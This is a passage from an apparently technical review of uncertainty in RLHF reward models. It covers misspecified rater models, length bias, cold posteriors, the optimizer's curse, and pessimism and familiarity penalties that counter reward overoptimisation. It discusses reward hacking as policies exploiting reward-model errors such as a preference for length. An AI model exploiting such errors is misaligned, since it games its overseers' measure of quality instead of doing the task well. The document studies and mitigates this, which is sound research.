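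Suitable pairs of gold models are hard to find. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compared two from different families and found that the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no exact answers to use instead. The paper used exact answers as one of the two standards on the mathematics problems, but 80 pairs of responses were still too few to give an informative limit on the ensemble's error. It estimates that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

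## Errors in the prior and in the model of the rater

Better approximations bring an estimate closer to the exact posterior, but the exact posterior can be wrong if its prior or likelihood is mistaken.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of its research agenda, names two obstacles to reward modelling. Generalisation error occurs when the reward model extends the raters' judgements wrongly to new responses. Label error comes from the limits of human judgement. A posterior can represent generalisation error, because reward functions that rank the training comparisons the same way may score a new response differently. The posterior cannot represent label error unless the likelihood describes the raters' mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model allows only for random mistakes, which average out as labels accumulate.

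### A shared bias towards length

Suppose raters favour longer answers, although length has no value in itself. An extra 100 words raises their judgement of an answer by 0.5 points, so if two answers differ only by those 100 words, they choose the longer one 62% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model with a length feature will learn a weight near 0.5. Each such comparison adds 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, to the curvature of the loss, so after n comparisons the weight has a standard deviation of about 2/√n.

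| Comparisons | Standard deviation of the length weight | 95% interval | Standard deviations between the estimate and the true value, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | −0.48 to 1.48 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.11 to 0.89 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 25 |

The interval still includes the true value after 16 comparisons, but after 10,000 the true value lies 25 standard deviations away. More data of the same kind only increase that distance.

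Held-out comparisons would not reveal the problem, because the reward model is well calibrated: it correctly predicts that raters will choose the longer answer 62% of the time. An answer with 1,000 unnecessary words gets 5 extra points with a standard deviation of 0.2, so subtracting one standard deviation still leaves 4.8 extra points. A system that requested human input only when it was uncertain would not request any about length.

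The Bradley-Terry model describes these raters' choices perfectly, but it is a mistake to treat the learned reward as a measure of quality. When the model is misspecified, no setting of its weights reproduces the choices, which is a different problem.

### Where the posterior settles under misspecification

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that even when the model is misspecified, the posterior concentrates near the distribution in the model with the smallest KL divergence from the true one as data accumulate. This holds if the prior puts enough probability near that distribution and the model is not too complex. For a reward model, that distribution corresponds to the reward function that best predicts the raters' choices, which need not be the one closest to their values.

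Suppose that raters give quality a weight of 1 but click at random in 10% of comparisons. Even a far better answer then loses 5% of the time, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model its chance of losing approaches 0 as the gap in quality grows. If the answers in every training pair differ by one unit of quality, the posterior converges to a weight of 0.89. If they all differ by four units, it converges to 0.66. A correct model of the raters would give 1 in both cases.

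Such distortions can change which response ranks higher. Suppose a unit of accuracy is worth as much as a unit of clarity, but the responses in each training pair differ either by one unit of accuracy or by four units of clarity. The reward model then scores a response with one extra unit of accuracy above a response with 1.2 extra units of clarity, and more data of the same kind will not correct this error.

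The width of the posterior can also be wrong. In a correct model with plenty of data, a Bayesian 95% interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated datasets, a result known as the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that this guarantee fails when the model is wrong. The posterior still becomes normal, with covariance V⁻¹/n, but the estimate varies between datasets with covariance

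V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n,

where V is the average curvature of the log loss for one observation and D is the covariance of its gradient. In a correct model, V equals D and the two formulas agree. Their example is a model that assumes observations with a variance of 1. If the variance is really 9, the 95% interval contains the mean in only 49% of datasets, and if it is 0.25, in nearly all of them.

*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves versions of the theorem for both correct and misspecified models without technical smoothness assumptions, provided the log-likelihood is concave and the prior is log-concave. A linear Bradley-Terry head with a Gaussian prior meets both conditions, so the warning about posterior width applies to the simplest Bayesian reward models as well as to complicated ones.

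*Variational bagging* (2025) proposes to correct the posterior's width by combining variational inference with resampled datasets. This kind of correction improves the error bars around the value the posterior settles on, but in the length example that value would still be 0.5.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a worse failure, in which the posterior does not settle on the best available answer. They fitted polynomials to data whose true curve was flat. About half the points had random noise and the other half lay exactly at the origin with no noise, but the model assumed equal noise everywhere. As the data grew, the posterior moved towards more and more complex curves. An average of many such curves can imitate noise that is small at the origin and larger elsewhere, so it predicts the data better than any single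 curve in the model, even though it estimates the true curve less accurately.

They repaired this by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, called the learning rate, which the SafeBayes procedure sets from the data. In one example with 100 points, the learning rate was about 0.4, so each point counted as two fifths of an observation. Preference data also mix nearly unanimous pairs with noisy ones. However, the Bradley-Terry model already allows some pairs to be noisier than others, so the regression result shows only that such a failure is possible in principle.

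### Preferences and biases that look the same

An obvious remedy for the length problem is to add the bias to the model. Let v be the true value of 100 extra words and b the raters' bias towards them. The probability that a rater chooses A is then

σ(Δq + (v + b)Δl),

where Δq is the difference in the other qualities and Δl the difference in length. The comparisons determine v + b but neither term alone. Raters may value length at 0.5 and have no bias, or give it no value and have a bias of 0.5. They may even dislike length, with v = −0.5, and have a bias of 1.

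If v and b have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1, v has a posterior mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.71 even after unlimited comparisons. This represents the uncertainty better than 0.50 ± 0.02, but the data still don't determine how to divide the total between v and b. A developer who is confident that length is worthless could give v a prior standard deviation of 0.1. The posterior mean of v would then be 0.005, almost entirely because of the prior.

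In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour and which contains all of the person's rationality and bias. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour rules out no reward function.

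Scientists usually break such ties by preferring simple explanations, but here simplicity does not help. Three very simple explanations fit any behaviour:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces the observed actions whatever the reward.
- The person is perfectly rational and values exactly the actions they took.
- The person always picks the worst action and disvalues exactly the actions they took.

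Each of these explanations takes little more code than the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner also turns any sensible explanation into its opposite while adding almost no complexity. A prior that favours short programs therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

Parts of the argument are less secure. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" one. They also conjecture that a sensible account of human bias must be complicated, citing evidence such as cultural differences in what people consider rational. The argument about reversed rewards does not need that conjecture.

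People nevertheless infer one another's preferences every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared assumptions about what people want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. The Bradley-Terry model makes a strong one, that raters choose the better response more often than the worse one.

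In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied how much of the reward unlimited data would determine if the model of the rater were correct. They found that if people compare all possible stretches of behaviour and choose with Bradley-Terry noise, their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur.

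Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often raters prefer one option to another shows how large the gap in reward is. If raters made no mistakes, the better option would win every time, and the data would show only the order of the options. Skalse and colleagues stress that the information about the size of the gap depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, a win rate of 94% implies a gap of 2.8 under the Bradley-Terry model, but 4.5 if raters click at random in 10% of comparisons and follow the model in the rest. Skalse and colleagues leave the case of a wrong rater model to future work.

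Skalse and colleagues also point out that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same policy. The arbitrary constant for each prompt is therefore harmless, but the split between v and b matters, because the best policy writes longer answers if v is 0.5 and does not if v is 0.

### Richer models of the rater

Some studies have inferred biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work in which Owain Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences along with specific faults such as short-sighted planning. This approach needs a circumstance that changes the bias but not the preference.

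Time pressure might be such a circumstance for raters. Suppose that half of the 10,000 comparisons come from raters with unlimited time, and that only hurried raters have a bias towards length. We can then estimate v from the unhurried comparisons alone, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. But if unhurried raters have half the bias of hurried raters, the same method estimates v at 0.25, with the same standard deviation. A richer model replaces one assumption about raters with another, which may be easier to defend but can be just as wrong.

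AISI suggests two ways to model flawed judgement. One is partial observability, in which raters do not see everything that matters, such as an error that a program has hidden from its output. The other is a shortage of computing time, in which a proper check would take longer than raters have. A likelihood based on partial observability would leave the unseen parts of an answer uncertain, no matter how many raters approved the answer. To use such a likelihood, developers would have to specify what each rater could see.

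Another approach is to combine several kinds of feedback. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. But they also find that most sources from a single environment have similar ambiguities.

Careful checks by experts could provide information about length that ordinary labels lack. Suppose that experts without the bias judge 400 pairs. The length weight estimated from their labels would be near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, which rules out 0.5. But if developers simply added these labels to the 10,000 ordinary ones, the combined estimate would be about 0.48. The experts' labels help only if the likelihood gives ordinary raters a separate bias term. Expert time is also expensive, and even experts may be unable to check the hardest answers.

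Sparse priors do not provide such a term. Duan and colleagues partly blame overoptimisation on systematic biases in human labels, including length and style, and describe the sparsity of their non-negative reward model as implicit debiasing. But their likelihood is still Bradley-Terry. In the length example, setting the weight to 0 instead of 0.5 lowers the log-likelihood of 10,000 comparisons by about 300 nats. A prior would have to favour zero by a factor of about e³⁰⁰ to overcome this. Sparsity can remove a bias that the network learned by accident, but not one that the raters consistently show.

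### What a prior over weights implies about rewards

The effect of a Gaussian weight prior on rewards depends on the rest of the network. For example, a linear head might have 4,096 features and a prior variance of 1 on each weight. If two responses differ by one unit in every feature, the gap between their rewards has a prior standard deviation of 64. Before any data arrive, about 96% of the reward functions drawn from this prior would give the first response a probability of winning above 0.95 or below 0.05. The average of these probabilities is 0.5, which doesn't show how extreme the individual functions are.

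Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found the same pattern in a 20-layer image classifier. They drew random weights from a standard normal prior and ran the network on real photographs. With a typical draw, the network assigned nearly all the images to the same few classes, although its predictions averaged over many draws were close to uniform.

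In a reward model with a fixed backbone, the pretrained features also act as an unstated prior. The prior covariance between two responses' rewards is proportional to the inner product of their feature vectors, so the backbone determines which responses are likely to have similar rewards under the prior. The scale of each feature also affects the prior. If responses typically differ by 10 units in a length feature and by 0.1 in an accuracy feature, and both weights have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the prior standard deviation of the effect on reward is 100 times as large for length as for accuracy. For a typical difference in accuracy to change the reward by one point, the accuracy weight would have to be 10, which is ten prior standard deviations from zero. No developer chose this assumption, and it would change with a different pretrained model.

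Changing the shape of the prior does not seem to help much. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on three image datasets, using seven approximate inference methods. The results depended heavily on the inference method and little on the prior. The study used fixed settings for each prior and did not test priors designed for a particular network or defined directly on the network's outputs. An earlier study by Fortuin and colleagues used MCMC sampling, which takes more computation, and found that heavier-tailed priors could improve predictions. Less accurate inference may therefore hide the effect of a better prior.

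### The cold posterior effect

If the likelihood and prior are right, the exact posterior should on average give the best predictions. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by changing the posterior's temperature T:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T).

A temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A smaller T gives a narrower, "cold" posterior. At T = 0.1, each observation counts ten times, and as T approaches zero, only the best-fitting weights remain.

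Cold posteriors (T < 1) predicted better than the posterior at T = 1. On photographs, accuracy improved clearly once T was below 0.1, and even T = 0.0001 did better than T = 1. For judging whether film reviews were positive, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. At T = 1, the Bayesian average did worse than a single network with ordinary training. In a further test on simpler networks, larger ones needed lower temperatures.

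Researchers still dispute the cause of the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues first checked their sampling method on small networks, with data generated from the assumed model and prior. A temperature of T = 1 was best there, as theory predicts, so they suspected the prior. But they found the effect at every prior variance they tried, and concluded that rescaling the prior would not remove it.

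Izmailov and colleagues, whose sampling used much more computation, attributed the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Without augmentation, they saw no such effect, and the ordinary posterior did better than a single network on both the photographs and the film reviews. The experiments in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) complicate this explanation because they produced the effect with augmentation alone, with the prior alone and with data curation alone.

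Preference datasets can also be curated, meaning that only examples with clear labels are kept. Suppose three raters judge each pair, and developers keep only the pairs on which all three agree. The probability that all three choose A is σ(d)³, where d is the reward gap, but a standard reward model counts the recorded label once, as σ(d). Cubing the likelihood would be correct here, and the result would look like a cold posterior. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), however, curation explains only part of the cold posterior effect.

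Approximating the posterior can distort predictive variance even when the prior and likelihood are correct. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied this in linear regression, using an approximation that treats all weights as independent. They proved that it gives too much variance, on average, for inputs like the training data. In other directions it gives too little.

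The same thing happens to a linear reward head. Suppose that in each of 1,000 comparisons, one answer is one unit longer and one unit more detailed than the other. If p(1 − p) averages 0.2 and each weight has a prior variance of 1, the standard deviations of the reward gap are as follows.

| Posterior | New pair differs by +1 in length and +1 in detail | New pair differs by +1 in length and −1 in detail |
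|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.07 | 1.41 |
| Independent weights, T = 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Independent weights, T = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Cooling the approximation to T = 0.5 corrects the error bar for the familiar kind of pair. But for a long answer with little detail, which the raters never saw, cooling makes the error bar 20 times too narrow, up from 14. Odgers and colleagues found the same trade-off in their regression tasks, where a temperature above 1 worked better on unfamiliar inputs. A developer who tunes T on held-out comparisons from the starting policy would therefore choose the cooled version and have the least warning about the responses that optimisation is most likely to find.

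Cheng and colleagues' results fit this account. Temperature mattered most for methods that treat the weights as independent, had mixed effects for the Laplace approximation, and mattered less for ensembles in which a repulsive term keeps the networks apart. Their experiments, like most in this literature, used image classifiers, so they do not show how large the effect is in a reward model.

### What tempering does to the error bars

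For a Gaussian posterior, temperature T multiplies every variance by T and every standard deviation by √T. At T = 0.01, the length weight's standard deviation falls from 0.02 to 0.002, and its true value lies 250 standard deviations from the posterior mean instead of 25.

A tempered posterior no longer follows from the stated model and data, because its width depends partly on a number that developers tuned for another purpose, usually predictive accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues list several variational studies that gave the KL term a weight between 10⁻⁵ and 0.5, which has a similar effect. Duan and colleagues' reward model uses a weight of 10⁻⁵, at the bottom of that range. The adjustable multiplier on the error bars in *RewardUQ* also acts as a temperature. The resulting intervals may still be useful, but developers can justify them only by testing them.

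Better performance does not show that the uncertainty estimates are right. *Priors Matter* (2025) examined agents that learn to play simple video games using a posterior over the value of each action. Scores were higher at lower posterior temperatures, although cooling the posterior deliberately understates the agents' uncertainty.

A preference dataset can contain both labels that the Bradley-Terry likelihood underweights, such as unanimous ones, and labels that it overweights, such as the 36 overlapping pairs from one ranking of nine responses. A single temperature for the whole dataset cannot correct both, because it either reduces the weight of all the data, as Grünwald and van Ommen's learning rate does, or increases it, as a cold posterior does. Developers who know how they collected the labels can instead use the correct likelihood term for each kind, and the result is still an ordinary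 posterior.

### Averaging over weights that the data never tested

Bayesian averaging can reduce accuracy under covariate shift, which is a change in the inputs between training and use, even though one argument for it is that it should help most on unfamiliar inputs, where many explanations remain possible. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studies why, starting from the 20-layer image classifier described earlier. The classifier's Bayesian average did worse than a single network on heavily corrupted images. At the highest level of pixelation, the average was 44% accurate and the single network 69%.

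They explain this with images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to it never affect a prediction during training, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise later brightens the corners, each sampled network multiplies those pixels by random weights and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training with weight decay sets the same weights to zero, so the single network it produces ignores the corners. The same problem arises with any combination of inputs that never varies in training.

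Cold posteriors at T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average, and priors with heavier tails did not solve the problem.

A linear reward head is less affected. The humour weight in the earlier example, which no comparison tested, keeps its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. In an exact average over the weights, humour has no effect on the predicted reward, and the error bar correctly reflects that its true effect is unknown. An average over ten random samples of the weights would typically be off by about one point for a response with three extra units of humour. In a deep network, even an exact average can be wrong, because random signals passing through non-linear layers do not cancel.

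Izmailov and colleagues improved accuracy with a prior that gives very little variance to first-layer weights in directions where the training inputs do not vary. This amounts to assuming that features absent from the training data do not matter, which is often sensible for an image classifier facing random noise. In a reward model trained on data without humour, the same assumption would give humour a value near zero with a small error bar. A penalty on uncertain rewards would then no longer discourage a policy from filling its answers with jokes.

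## Training a policy on an uncertain reward

People who repeatedly choose the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if no estimate is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and illustrates it with three options whose true values are all zero and whose estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks it expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

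The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error averages at least zero.

The effect shrinks when the true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options whose true values are one point apart, their 2007 correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. Errors shared by all the options don't contribute to the effect, since they raise or lower every estimate together.

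### What the posterior mean already corrects

Suppose best-of-n sampling chooses among 100 responses. Their true rewards have a standard normal distribution, and so do the errors in their scores. The top score averages about 3.55, but the true reward of the top-scoring response averages only 1.77.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank options by posterior mean. If true rewards have mean 0 and variance τ², and a score s has noise variance v, the posterior mean is

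s · τ²/(τ² + v).

In the example, this halves every score, so the forecast for the top response is 1.77, which is correct on average. The top response stays the same because halving the scores does not change their order.

Shrinkage can change the ranking of responses when some scores are noisier than others. With τ² = 1, a score of 3 with noise variance 3 shrinks to 0.75, and a score of 2 with noise variance 0.5 shrinks to 1.33, so the second response becomes the better choice. Shrinkage lowers positive scores, as a penalty for uncertainty would, but it raises negative ones. A score of −3 with noise variance 3 rises to −0.75, whereas a penalty would lower it further.

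A correct posterior mean therefore already protects against disappointment. A reward model trained with weight decay may already provide one, since its ordinary score is the posterior mean under the Laplace approximation. Ramachandran and Amir's result implies that maximising expected reward also requires only the posterior mean, with or without a KL penalty. Two responses with a posterior mean of 1 are equally good by this standard, even if their standard deviations are 0.1 and 3.

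The protection depends on the prior, and Ben-Haim (2019) asks in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* where the necessary distributions are supposed to come from. Suppose a developer assumes a prior variance of τ² = 9 when the correct value is 1. The scores of 3 and 2 then shrink to 2.25 and 1.89, and the noisier response again scores higher.

### What pessimism guarantees

Pessimism goes further and lowers a response's reward when that reward is uncertain. The main theoretical case for it comes from offline learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that an option with few samples can have the highest average by luck, even if the data clearly show that another option is good. The usual remedy is to choose the option with the highest lower confidence bound.

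Suppose L(y) is a lower bound that holds for the reward of every response. If the algorithm picks the response with the highest bound, then

r(chosen) ≥ L(chosen) ≥ L(best).

The loss, r(best) − r(chosen), is therefore at most r(best) − L(best). This bound requires no prior and depends only on how well the data cover the best response, so poor data about other responses do not loosen it.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, extend this to the KL-regularised objective. Their algorithm sees noisy rewards for a finite set of responses and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√N from a response seen N times. With n samples and a strong enough KL penalty, its loss is at most of the order of

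S · A · C/(βn),

where S is the number of prompts, A the number of responses and C the highest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the starting policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case.

An earlier guarantee for a method without pessimism contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.05. But rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so C can also be as large as exp(1/β). Pessimism has a much better guarantee only if good responses are already fairly common under the starting policy. Both guarantees are upper limits on the loss, and the method without pessimism may do better than its limit.

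Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, reach the opposite conclusion about pessimism. They measure regret, the shortfall from the best available option, and look for the option whose regret stays low with high posterior probability. In a simple version of their example, one option is certain to be worth 0 and several others each have a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean makes all the options equal, and with any larger penalty the algorithm picks the option worth 0. They prove that this choice can have far higher regret than taking the option with the highest mean. In their simulations, they found no penalty strength that beat taking the highest mean.

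Ji and colleagues' guarantee holds whatever the true rewards are, whereas Petrik and colleagues measure regret under the posterior and so assume that the posterior is right. One purpose of pessimism is to protect against a wrong posterior. Petrik and colleagues also accept that lower bounds are the right tool if the aim is a high reward at a low percentile rather than low regret.

Caution makes more sense for a language model when the reward model's errors are correlated, as they usually are in overoptimisation. Suppose a policy answers 1,000 prompts, and on each one it can take an uncertain option with an expected gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the average gain will almost certainly be between 0.9 and 1.1, so there is little reason for caution. If all 1,000 gains depend on the same belief, such as that longer answers are better, they succeed or fail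 together, and there is a 16% chance of an average loss.

### A bonus or a penalty from the same posterior

Hahami and colleagues derive two ways to turn a distribution over a response's reward into one number, which replaces r in the KL-regularised objective. The two results have opposite signs.

The first derivation treats policy training as inference. It imagines an event, "this response is optimal", whose probability is proportional to exp(r/β). Conditioning the starting policy on that event gives the usual optimal policy, π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z. If r is uncertain, averaging the event's probability over the posterior gives an effective reward of

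β log E[exp(r/β)], which is μ + σ²/(2β)

if the reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Uncertainty earns a bonus, because the exponential gives more weight to a high reward than it takes away for an equally low one.

Bayes' rule alone does not imply this bonus. It comes from averaging exp(r/β) instead of r.

The second derivation imagines an adversary who replaces the posterior p with a worse distribution Q, but pays for the change:

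min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The adversary's best choice is to weight the probability of each possible reward r by exp(−r/β). For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this lowers the mean by σ²/β and leaves the variance unchanged. The effective reward is μ − σ²/(2β).

With μ = 1, σ² = 1 and β = 0.5, the adversary moves the mean from 1 to −1. The divergence is 2 nats, so the penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the total is −1 + 1 = 0. For the same response, the first derivation gives 2 and expected reward gives 1. Which of the three to use depends on the decision-maker's attitude to risk and trust in the posterior.

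The adversarial formula, known in finance as the entropic risk measure, includes the common rules for combining an ensemble's scores. As β grows, the adversary changes less, and the formula approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores are Gaussian, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

### Checking the assumptions behind the formula

The Gaussian assumption can fail badly when most of an ensemble overrates a response. If eight of ten members score a response 3 and the other two score it −1, the mean is 2.2, the minimum is −1 and the sample variance is 2.84.

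| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.64 |
| 0.05 | −0.92 | −26.2 |

At β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the Gaussian rule gives a reward far below any ensemble member's score. Hahami and colleagues note this problem but still recommend the Gaussian rule for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. With five members, the estimated variance is also typically off by 71%, so a penalty that should be 10 is off by about 7.

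The formula also uses one β for two purposes. In the training objective, β limits how far the policy moves, and in the adversary's problem it limits how wrong the posterior might be. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for both for simplicity and acknowledge that the two could differ. One advantage of sharing β is that if a developer doubles both the rewards and β, the penalty also doubles and the policy stays the same. If the penalty's multiplier were fixed, the penalty would quadruple.

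Fixing the multiplier at 1/(2β) requires well-calibrated variances, because error bars twice as wide as they should be make the penalty four times too large. In most experiments with ensembles, developers instead tune the multiplier, which can partly correct for miscalibrated variances.

The formula also ignores covariance, because it uses only the variance of each raw score. Suppose a reference response has a reward variance of 1. Response A has a variance of 1.5 but shares most of it with the reference, so the difference between their rewards has a variance of only 0.1. Response B has a variance of 0.5, independent of the reference, so its difference from the reference has a variance of 1.5. A looks riskier than B when judged by raw variance, but the human ratings leave little uncertainty about how A compares with the reference. Penalising the variance of the difference would correct this.

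Applying the formula to each response separately lets the adversary assume a different reward function for each one. An adversary limited to one function for all responses would subtract the variance of the policy's average reward, divided by 2β. Over the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example, that variance is 0.001 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are shared. The per-response formula subtracts the same amount in both cases.

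### Variance-aware policy optimisation

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use the variance to limit how far the policy moves instead of subtracting it from the reward. In theory, they limit

(π − π₀)ᵀ Σ (π − π₀),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors in the rewards. This is the variance of the policy's estimated gain over the starting policy, so a constant error in all the rewards would cancel. They assume, however, that errors are independent between responses, which rules out shared errors.

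In one illustration with three options, the worst option has the noisiest reward estimate. A policy that ignores the variances of the estimates does worse than random choice in 39% of simulated datasets, compared with 0.15% for a policy that uses them.

For language models, they use a KL penalty weighted by variance. The objective for each response is

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)).

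Banerjee and colleagues state that the optimal policy is then proportional to π₀ · exp(r/(βσ²)), which favours responses with a high ratio of reward to variance. Under this formula, the policy would depend on where the zero of the reward scale is set, which is arbitrary. Suppose response A has a reward of 2 and a variance of 1, and response B has a reward of 3 and a variance of 2. The ratios are 2 and 1.5, which favours A. Subtracting 10 from both rewards changes the ratios to −8 and −3.5, which favours B.

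The objective does not have this defect, because adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy maximises it. The stated formula is not its solution when variances differ. The correct one is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − c(x))/(βσ²(x, y)) − 1),

where c(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy avoids uncertainty even when the rewards are equal. With β = 1 and two responses that start at 50% each, with variances of 1 and 4, it gives the more certain response a probability of 74%.

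For each combination of policy and reward source, the team trained 80 policies with standard PPO and 80 with the variance-aware version. They then counted how often a trained policy scored below the starting policy.

| Policy | Source of rewards | Standard PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble of ten heads | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
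| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

The two methods' average rewards did not differ significantly, so the benefit was less variation between policies. For GPT-2, the variance of the average reward across the 80 policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012.

Only the GPT-2 row tests estimated uncertainty against a separate gold reward model. In the other rows, a language model gave each text a range of scores for its aesthetic value. PPO received a random number from that range as its reward, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The noise was therefore artificial, and the method was given its exact variance.

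Some of the added consistency may come from a stronger KL penalty. In the algorithm as printed, the log ratio is weighted by 1 in standard PPO and by σ² in the variance-aware version. The ensemble's variances averaged more than 4, so the variance-aware policies were penalized much more heavily for moving away from the starting policy. Only a comparison at equal KL divergence can separate this effect from the benefit of accounting for which rewards are uncertain.

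The method should help little if all responses are about equally uncertain, since it then amounts to an ordinary KL penalty. In an earlier simulation by Banerjee and Gopalan, when variances ranged from 3 to 100, the standard deviation of returns was 0.04 for the variance-aware method and 0.13 for the standard one. When variances ranged from 70 to 100, the standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.14.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

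Laplace and ensemble penalties improved gold scores in several small experiments, but a penalty need not come from a posterior. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise responses that look unfamiliar. They take the features that a frozen reward model computes at one of its layers and train a second, smaller network to predict those features from the text. The second network trains only on ordinary responses from the policy, without labels, so it should make larger errors on unusual ones. Its squared error α(x, y) becomes the penalty, and best-of-n picks the response with the highest

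r(x, y) − λα(x, y).

The name "caution" refers to curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for reaching states where a similar prediction fails.

The policy was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and n went up to 512. The team trained the second network on responses to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set. They also tested it on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which is not mainly mathematical. The table shows percentage accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

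| Rule for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty nearly removed the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar response worked best, which is stronger evidence about the reward model than about the penalty. Choosing the most familiar response is somewhat like taking a majority vote, and it works if the policy's typical answers are better than the ones the reward model scores highest.

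Format probably accounts for part of the gain. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format from first in the reward model's ranking of 1,000 answers to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer that followed the format rose from 976th to first.

What the second network predicts also affects accuracy. When it was trained to predict the output of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the main method. Larger versions of the second network predicted the reward model's features better but gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted them well for unusual responses.

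The penalty measures how far a response is from the policy's usual output, not how well human comparisons support its score, so more labels would not reduce it. It would be low for a familiar-looking response whose quality depends on something raters never compared.

### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval by checking it on held-out data, without needing a prior or a correct model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* applies this method to reward models trained on numerical ratings instead of comparisons. For each response, the reward model predicts quantiles that divide the possible ratings into bins of equal predicted probability, and the median serves as the reward.

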